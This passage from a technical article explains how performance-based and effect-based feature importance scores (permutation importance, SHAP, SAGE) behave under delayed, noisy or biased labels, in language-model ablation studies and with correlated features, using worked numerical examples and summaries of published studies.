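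A longer simulation would presumably have triggered it eventually. But at 300 cases a day, with even a one-month delay, the model makes about 9,000 predictions before the first label arrives. Performance-based importance scores have the same delay because they use the same labels.

Effect-based scores are available immediately because they don't need true labels. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, a study of emergency-department admissions during COVID-19, suggests averaging SHAP values over fixed periods to monitor each feature's importance. Checks like this can reveal changes in the inputs. For example, if a sensor fails and reports the same value for every patient, shuffling its column no longer changes any prediction.

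They cannot reveal that a feature has stopped helping. In the worked example, the model gives x2 a weight of 1 and the true weight is 3. Suppose the true weight changes after deployment:

| True weight of x2 | Rise in loss from shuffling x2 | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 3, as in training | 6 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | −2 | 2 |

The movement depends only on the model and the feature values, and neither has changed. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between the features and the label. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that monitoring systems should treat missing labels as normal, and notes that without labels they can detect only changes in the inputs.

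*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) acknowledges this limit and uses a simulation to show what new labels would add. X1 and X2 have the same distribution, and the label changes from X1²·X2 plus noise to X1·X2² plus noise. The overall distributions of the features and the label stay the same. SHAP values reveal the change only because the simulation fits a second model to the new labels and compares it with the first.

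*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that new labels in medicine can be expensive as well as slow to obtain. A hospital that cannot label every case could label a random sample of recent cases and use it to compute a less precise performance-based score.

Some labels are never observed. For example, a bank learns whether accepted applicants repay, but not whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Suppose the bank rejects everyone with a previous default. All accepted applicants then have the same value for that feature, so shuffling it among them changes nothing and its permutation importance is zero, even though the bank uses it to reject applicants. An effect-based score computed on all applicants would show its influence.

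Less extreme selection also distorts the score. If the features in the worked example are normally distributed and the bank accepts only applicants with a positive x1, the variance of x1 among them is 0.36 instead of 1. The permutation importance of x1 drops from 4 to about 1.45, although neither the model nor the true relationship has changed. To estimate the score for all applicants, a bank could accept a small random share of those it would normally reject and give them more weight in the calculation. This costs money because these applicants will probably default more often.

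### Noisy and biased labels

Labels can also be wrong. Suppose each recorded label is the true label plus an error e. The error is the same before and after shuffling, so its square cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

rise with recorded labels = rise with true labels + 2·E[e·(f − f′)]

If the errors average zero and are independent of the features and the shuffle, the last term is zero. Noise in the labels used for scoring therefore doesn't change the expected rise in squared error. But it does make the estimate less precise. With one shuffle of n cases and errors with standard deviation σ, the noise alone gives the score a standard error of

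2σ · √(movement / n)

For the worked example with 1,000 cases and σ = 10, this gives:

| Feature | Expected rise | Movement | Standard error due to label noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 8 | 1.8 |
| x2 | 6 | 2 | 0.9 |
| x3 | 0 | 4.5 | 1.3 |

The features that move the predictions most have the least precise scores, even if those features are only noise. The difference of 2 between x1 and x2 has a standard error of 2, so an analyst could easily rank them in the wrong order. Reducing these standard errors to a tenth of their size would take 100 times as many cases.

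The ratio version of permutation importance is less robust, because label noise adds the same amount to the loss before and after shuffling. For x2, the ratio falls from about 1.73 when the noise variance is 1 to 1.06 when it is 100.

The result also fails for yes-or-no labels with some randomly flipped. An error can only turn a true 1 into a 0, so the errors do not average to zero for each true label. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 0.8 probability of disease, and shuffling a feature changes this to 0.5. With true labels, the squared error rises by 0.09. If 10% of the labels are flipped at random, only 74% of the group appear to have the disease, and the rise shrinks to 0.054.

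Systematic label errors do more damage than random ones. Suppose the worked example is about job performance, and the recorded label is a manager's rating. The noise feature x3 measures how much an employee's background resembles the manager's. It has nothing to do with how well people work, but managers add 1.5·x3 to their ratings. The model also gives x3 a weight of 1.5, which matches the managers' bias, so x3's permutation importance rises from 0 to 4.5.

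Testing on new cases does not help because held-out ratings have the same bias, and a larger sample only makes the misleading score more precise. Removing x3 from the model would lower the squared error by 2.25 against true performance but raise it by 2.25 against the ratings. The movement is 4.5 with either label. It shows that the model relies on x3, but someone still has to judge whether it should.

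Labels chosen because they arrive early can be biased in the same way. A bank that cannot wait for its loans to end might use missed payments in the first three months as the label. The score then measures how much a feature helps predict early missed payments, and it could be low for a feature that predicts only later defaults.

### The model's outputs as stand-in labels

An analyst without labels could use the model's own predictions instead, but, as shown earlier, this turns a performance-based score into an effect-based one. The software may still report the result as a rise in loss, but the calculation treats the model as always right, so no feature can have a negative score.

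The result can still be useful if the analyst describes it correctly. When the stand-in labels are accept-or-reject decisions and the metric is accuracy, the drop in accuracy is the share of decisions that shuffling reverses. In the earlier bank example, it would be false to report that the model "loses 26 points of accuracy without x3", because nobody checked the decisions against repayments.

Surrogate models carry a similar risk. Dandl and colleagues train a small decision tree to imitate a boosted-tree model of credit risk, and the two agree on about 82% of the test applicants. This figure measures how well the small tree imitates the larger model. Either model's accuracy against the true labels could be higher or lower. Computing the small tree's permutation importance against the larger model's predictions would show which features help it imitate that model.

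Taking the labels from a different, better model doesn't fully solve the problem. The score then measures how much a feature helps the first model agree with the second, and any consistent mistakes in the second model act like biased labels.

### Ablation studies of language models

Researchers face the same choice when they score a language model's internal components instead of its input features. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In an ablation study, researchers disable a component and can then measure either the rise in loss on the token that actually comes next in a text or the divergence between the new probabilities and those of the intact model.

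Suppose a text says that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Before the last word, the intact model gives Sydney a probability of 0.7 and Canberra 0.3, and disabling a component swaps these probabilities. The log loss on the actual token falls from 1.20 to 0.36, so the performance-based score is −0.85, meaning the component hurt performance on this token. The effect-based score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's probabilities, is 0.34 and would be the same if the text had said Sydney.

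Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) use the loss on the actual next token in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They study attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and compare a standard model with one that grew during training by copying its own layers and one that applies the same block of layers repeatedly. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it. Function-vector heads carry information about the task demonstrated by examples in the prompt.

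The researchers replaced the outputs of selected heads with their average values and measured the rise in loss at each position in the text. With 9% of heads disabled, the rise from disabling function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early tokens, while the rise from disabling induction heads kept growing. Induction heads eventually mattered more in the grown and looped models, but function-vector heads continued to matter more in the standard model. Because the loss is calculated from the actual text, these results show which heads help the models predict that text.

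Labels are easy to get here, because any existing text supplies its own next tokens. But each label is noisy, since it is only one of many plausible continuations, so the score needs many tokens to be precise. An open-ended request such as "write a poem" has no correct next token. Divergence can be computed for any prompt and uses all the predicted probabilities.

In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) disabled components of a model and measured how far its output probabilities diverged from those of the intact model. They ranked components by synergy, a measure of how much information pairs of components carry only together. In four open models, disabling the most synergistic components first caused more divergence than disabling components in random order.

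They describe this divergence as a proxy for performance, but it can't serve as one on its own because disabling a harmful component also changes the output. Their second experiment gives better evidence because it measures accuracy on mathematics problems with known answers. Adding random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the components reduced accuracy more than disturbing random or redundant components did. But adding noise is a different intervention from disabling a component, so this result doesn't show how much accuracy the models lost in the first experiment.

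In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate the components behind a behaviour, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that researchers often mix the two aims. Some studies search for components with any strong effect, then judge them by how well they perform. Mueller and colleagues call the aims "valid but complementary" and give each its own metric. Both metrics use the share of the full model's preference for the correct answer that a set of components reproduces, measured across sets of many sizes. A set that reproduces 120% of the preference scores higher on the performance metric than one that reproduces 100%, but lower on the other metric because it is 20 points away from the full model.

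Researchers who have the correct tokens can compute both kinds of score from the same run, so the second takes almost no extra computation. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), for example, records whether the ablated model's top prediction is correct and how far its probabilities diverge from the intact model's.

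## Correlated features

Performance-based and effect-based scores computed from a single run differ only in whether they use labels. Methods such as permutation importance and SHAP can also differ in how they disturb a feature, and when features are correlated, this difference can matter more than the choice between performance and effect. An analyst whose methods disagree should therefore check how each one disturbed the feature before interpreting the scores.

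### Three ways to remove a feature

Suppose x1 and x2 are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so they are usually high or low together. An analyst wants to remove x1 from a case where x2 is 2.

With marginal replacement, she draws a new x1 from all the cases, ignoring x2, as shuffling does. Half of the values she draws are negative, although almost no real case with x2 = 2 has a negative x1. With conditional replacement, she draws x1 from the values it takes when x2 = 2, which average 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44. With refitting, she trains a new model on x2 alone.

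Marginal replacement, conditional replacement and refitting without x1 all produce new predictions. Comparing these with the labels gives a performance score, and comparing them with the old predictions gives an effect score. Marginal replacement breaks x1's links with both x2 and the label, so both scores reflect everything the model does with x1. Conditional replacement keeps the information about x1 that x2 contains, so both scores reflect only what x1 adds to x2. The performance score from refitting also reflects only what x1 adds to x2. The effect score from refitting is harder to interpret, because two separately trained models can differ for reasons unrelated to x1, such as random starting weights.

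Conditional replacement is difficult because the analyst has to know which values are plausible. Fisher and colleagues suggest predicting the feature from the others, shuffling the prediction errors among the cases and adding them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still produce values outside the feature's range. They instead use ranks to convert every feature to a normal scale, shuffle the errors on that scale and convert the results back. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if the features have a particular kind of dependence, called a Gaussian copula, which real data may not have.

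### A correlated pair in numbers

If the label is Y = x1 and the model is f = x1, the model predicts perfectly and ignores x2. SAGE removes x1 by averaging the predictions over replacement values for x1.

Marginal replacement makes the average prediction 0 for every x2, so the squared error rises from 0 to 1, the variance of x1. Conditional replacement makes the average prediction 0.9·x2, so the squared error rises only to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Refitting also gives 0.19, because 0.9·x2 is the best model that uses x2 alone.

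The Shapley value also counts what x2 explains when x1 is missing. Under conditional replacement, x2 explains 0.81 if it comes first, and x1 then adds 0.19. If x1 comes first, it explains 1 and x2 adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.595 for x1 and 0.405 for x2, even though the model does not use x2.

| How the feature is removed | Marginal: x1 | Marginal: x2 | Conditional: x1 | Conditional: x2 |
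|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, predictions averaged | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Alone, one replacement value per case | 2 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |
| In every order (Shapley value) | 1 | 0 | 0.595 | 0.405 |

Because f is the conditional mean, every number in the table measures both how much performance drops and how much the predictions change. If one method gives x1 a score of 1 and another gives it 0.595, the difference comes entirely from how each method replaces x1.

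Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, derive Shapley shares of 1 − ρ²/2 for x1 and ρ²/2 for x2 at any correlation ρ. They also show that x1 has a first-order Sobol index of 1 but a total index of only 0.19. With independent features, the first-order index can't exceed the total index. The corresponding indices for x2 are 0.81 and 0, which they interpret to mean that x2 matters only through its correlation with x1.

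### Predictions where there are no data

The example is unusually simple because f = x1 holds for every combination of feature values. A trained model has learned only from the combinations in its training data, so its predictions for other combinations are extrapolations. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) points out that if a model uses both gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status requires it to make predictions for pregnant men.

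One of their demonstrations is nearly the same as the correlated pair. The label was x1 plus a little noise, x2 had no influence, and the correlation was 0.9. They trained random forests on 200 cases at a time. Among the real cases, the forests' predictions depended mainly on x1. In the empty region where x1 is high and x2 is low, they depended on both features. A tree predicts the average label of the training cases in a leaf, so a leaf that covers an empty region must also include cases from outside it. Depending on the splits, those cases may be high on both features or low on both. Shuffling x2 therefore changes the predictions and makes x2 appear important. Neural networks had a different problem. One hundred networks trained on such data disagreed more with one another at points farther from the data.

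Hooker and Mentch ran a larger simulation with 2,000 cases and ten features with known weights, five of them equal to 1. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for linear models, forests and neural networks. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the rankings for the forests and networks placed these two above the three other features with a weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. More data removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but not when it was strong. The rankings for the linear models stayed correct throughout because the true relationship was linear, so these models extrapolated correctly.

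Using labels does not prevent this problem. Suppose x1 and x2 are exact copies with variance 1, the label equals x1, and the model is f = 11·x1 − 10·x2. The model is correct for every real case. Shuffling x1 raises the mean squared error by 242, and the mean squared change in the predictions is also 242. For f = x1, both scores would be 2.

Borgonovo and colleagues found errors of this kind in a well-known set of Boston house prices. They fitted a linear regression that included products of features and had an R² of about 0.92 on test data. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84.3. Their conditional replacement raised it by 0.72. SHAP also gave the property-tax rate a contribution of 448 for a house with a predicted price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), and one of the predictions used to compute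 that contribution was about −1,000. A random forest was much less affected, because its predictions are averages of training labels and cannot fall outside the range of those labels.

A second version of conditional replacement, based on knockoff copies, gave the zoning feature a score of 54 instead of 0.72. So conditional scores can depend heavily on how the analyst generates plausible values.

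A score that relies on extrapolation can still be useful. In *Relative Feature Importance*, König, Molnar and colleagues (2020) argue that testing a model on unusual combinations of feature values reveals more of its mechanism, which matters for purposes such as safety. For example, if a faulty sensor could produce those combinations, an engineer needs to know how the model would respond.

### Alternatives to shuffling

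Hooker and Mentch recommend replacing permutation importance with conditional replacement, or with refitting the model after dropping, shuffling or conditionally replacing the feature. Refitting on a shuffled column keeps the number of features the same, which makes the two models easier to compare. The journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), notes in its subtitle that "variable importance requires at least one more model". The extra model predicts either the label or the feature being replaced.

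For least-squares linear models, Hooker and Mentch prove that each of these scores is approximately the feature's squared weight times the part of its variance that cannot be predicted from the other features, apart from a factor of two. In their simulations, the scores also ranked features similarly for forests and neural networks. Hooker and Mentch advise removing correlated features together as well as one at a time, because these features can substitute for one another.

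In data on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when it was shuffled without retraining the random forest, but low when the forest was retrained. Nobody knows the correct ranking for these data, so the example shows only that whether the forest is retrained could change which features an analyst keeps.

### A test for extrapolation

Retraining a model for every feature can take a long time, so it would help to know when plain shuffling is safe. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for random forests:

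1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and train the forest. This column is independent of all the other features.
2. Shuffle a feature. For each altered case, find the training cases that share a leaf with it in each tree, and calculate their average distance from the case.
3. Do the same after shuffling the random column.
4. Subtract the random column's distance from the feature's distance in each case, and average the differences. Then randomly swap the two distances within cases many times to see how often chance alone gives such an extreme average.

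A low p-value means that shuffling the feature takes cases unusually far from the data behind the forest's predictions.

In one simulation with 500 cases and eight features, two features had a correlation of 0.75. A test for dependence gave them p-values between 0.0001 and 0.0002, while the median p-values for the independent features were well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between the sine and cosine of the same angle, which were uncorrelated. In another simulation, six of the eight features formed two correlated groups of three. Plain permutation importance ranked the two independent features last, but they ranked first with conditional replacement.

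Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional score as the truth, so their results show that the test can find where the two replacements disagree, but they don't show which one an analyst should prefer. The test uses no labels, so its warning applies equally to effect-based scores from shuffled data. The test becomes unreliable with many features because the distances between cases become nearly equal. In simulations with 50 to 150 cases, p-values for dependent features rose as the number of features grew from 10 to 250. For gene data with thousands of features, Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining correlated features into a few groups.

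### Separating interaction from dependence

Avoiding extrapolation does not make a score easy to interpret. When refitting gives a feature a low score, the feature may be useless, or it may be useful but replaceable. König, Günther and von Luxburg address this in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* by splitting the score into three parts:

refitting score of j = what j explains alone + interaction − dependence

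To estimate these parts, an analyst trains three models besides the full one. The first uses only j, and the second uses only the other features. The third is the sum of a function of j and a function of the other features, so j cannot interact with them. The interaction part is the variance that the full model explains beyond this additive model, and the dependence part is the remainder.

For the correlated pair, x1 scores 1 + 0 − 0.81 = 0.19 and x2 scores 0.81 + 0 − 0.81 = 0. The split shows that x2 is informative but redundant, which cannot be seen from its score of zero alone.

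Interaction and dependence can also cancel each other out. In one of the paper's examples, the label is x1 + x2 + √6·x1·x2 and the features have a correlation of 0.5. Each feature alone explains half of the variance, and together they explain all of it. These numbers would be the same if the features were independent and the label had no product term. The decomposition distinguishes the two cases because it shows that, in the example, the interaction adds 26% of the variance and the dependence removes 26%.

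Dependence between features can even increase a feature's importance score. Suppose homework adds four points to an exam result and a review session adds two, but students who did the homework tend to skip the session. With the numbers in the paper, attendance alone does not help predict the result, because most students who attend have not done the homework. Yet removing attendance from a model that includes homework raises the squared error by 0.75.

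Similar patterns appeared in data on 6,496 wines. Citric acidity was one of the best predictors by itself, but its refitting score was near zero because it shared most of its information with volatile acidity. Residual sugar was useful mainly in combination with density.

### Should an unused feature score zero?

In the correlated pair, the model ignores x2, but conditional replacement gives it a Shapley share of 0.405. Researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake. The dispute does not affect permutation importance, because König, Molnar and colleagues prove that changing only a feature the model ignores gives a score of zero, whichever replacement the analyst uses. Shapley values differ because they also include how much knowing x2 changes the expected prediction when x1 is missing.

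Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that a feature the model ignores must score zero. In their example, the model is f = x1, and x1 and x2 are yes-or-no features that are always equal. When both are 1, the prediction exceeds the average by 0.5, and conditional replacement credits each feature with 0.25. They argue that a program's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the features in the outside world, so an analyst measuring the effect of setting one input should leave the others at their usual values. This is marginal replacement, which SHAP's creators had presented as an approximation to conditional replacement. Janzing and colleagues consider it the correct definition and object to attempts to "improve" it.

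Developers have a practical reason to prefer marginal replacement. If a model uses body-mass index (BMI) but not weight, marginal replacement can show which of the two it uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes this as useful for debugging. Conditional scores also depend on which unused features the analyst includes. If she adds nine exact copies of x1 that the model ignores, the Shapley share of x1 drops to a tenth of what it was, although the model has not changed.

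*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional replacement for risk management, because marginal replacement tests the model on cases that never occur and can give correlated features implausibly large scores. Covert and colleagues note that SAGE can assign importance to features the model doesn't use, "which in some cases may be desirable".

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years from four features, leaving out BMI. Conditional SHAP still gave BMI some importance because it was correlated with the features in the model. This could help an auditor discover that a model indirectly depends on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded.

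In another experiment, they used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then fitted a lasso, which tends to select only one feature from a correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional SHAP identified more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would not want to discard one because the lasso selected a correlated one instead.

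For loan applicants, however, marginal SHAP did better. Chen and colleagues set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, and the predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. This test favours marginal replacement by design, because it changes features without changing the others correlated with them. The gene test also favours one kind of score, the kind that spreads credit among correlated features. The experiments support the researchers' conclusion that the choice of score depends on whether the goal is to explain the model or learn about the data, but neither can show which score is right in general.

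In Raskutti and colleagues' terms, x2 is functionally irrelevant but statistically relevant. A report could state both facts separately, whereas a share of 0.405 combines them. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) proposes dividing the variance differently, in a way meant to detect unused features while still accounting for correlation.

An auditor looking for a proxy can get a more direct answer from the method of König, Molnar and colleagues, which replaces a feature's values while preserving its relationship with any chosen set of variables, including variables the model never received. In the correlated pair, plain shuffling gives x1 a score of 2. If the replacement preserves the relationship between x1 and x2, the score drops to 0.38, so the model relies on x1 mostly for information that x2 also carries.

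### Comparing scores fairly

To see the effects of score and replacement separately, keep the label Y = x1 but let the model be f = x2, so that it relies on a proxy. The Shapley values are:

| What the score measures | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Lost performance (SAGE) | x1: 0, x2: 0.8 | x1: 0.495, x2: 0.305 |
| Movement (Shapley effects) | x1: 0, x2: 1 | x1: 0.405, x2: 0.595 |

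With marginal replacement, both scores give all the credit to x2. With conditional replacement, they rank the features in opposite orders. When only x1 is known, the average prediction is 0.9·x1, which is closer to the label than the model's own prediction, so x1 has the higher performance-based score. The effect-based score is still higher for x2 because the model's output is x2.

Permutation importance measures lost performance with marginal replacement. SHAP measures movement, but its replacement depends on the version. Janzing and colleagues mention that SHAP's program for tree models switched to marginal replacement. Comparing permutation importance with conditional SHAP therefore changes the score and the replacement at once, and the result can mislead in either direction:

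| Model | Permutation importance | Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | What the comparison suggests | Effect of the score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x1 | x1: 2, x2: 0 | x1: 0.50, x2: 0.36 | Performance and effect disagree about x2 | None, with either replacement |
| f = x2 | x1: 0, x2: 1.8 | x1: 0.36, x2: 0.50 | Both rank x2 first | The order reverses with conditional replacement |

Even marginal SHAP differs from permutation importance in more than not using labels. It also averages over the orders in which features can be added and takes absolute values instead of squares. To isolate the effect of using labels, an analyst can compute the rise in squared error and the mean squared change in predictions from the same shuffled table, or compare SAGE with Shapley effects using the same replacement values.
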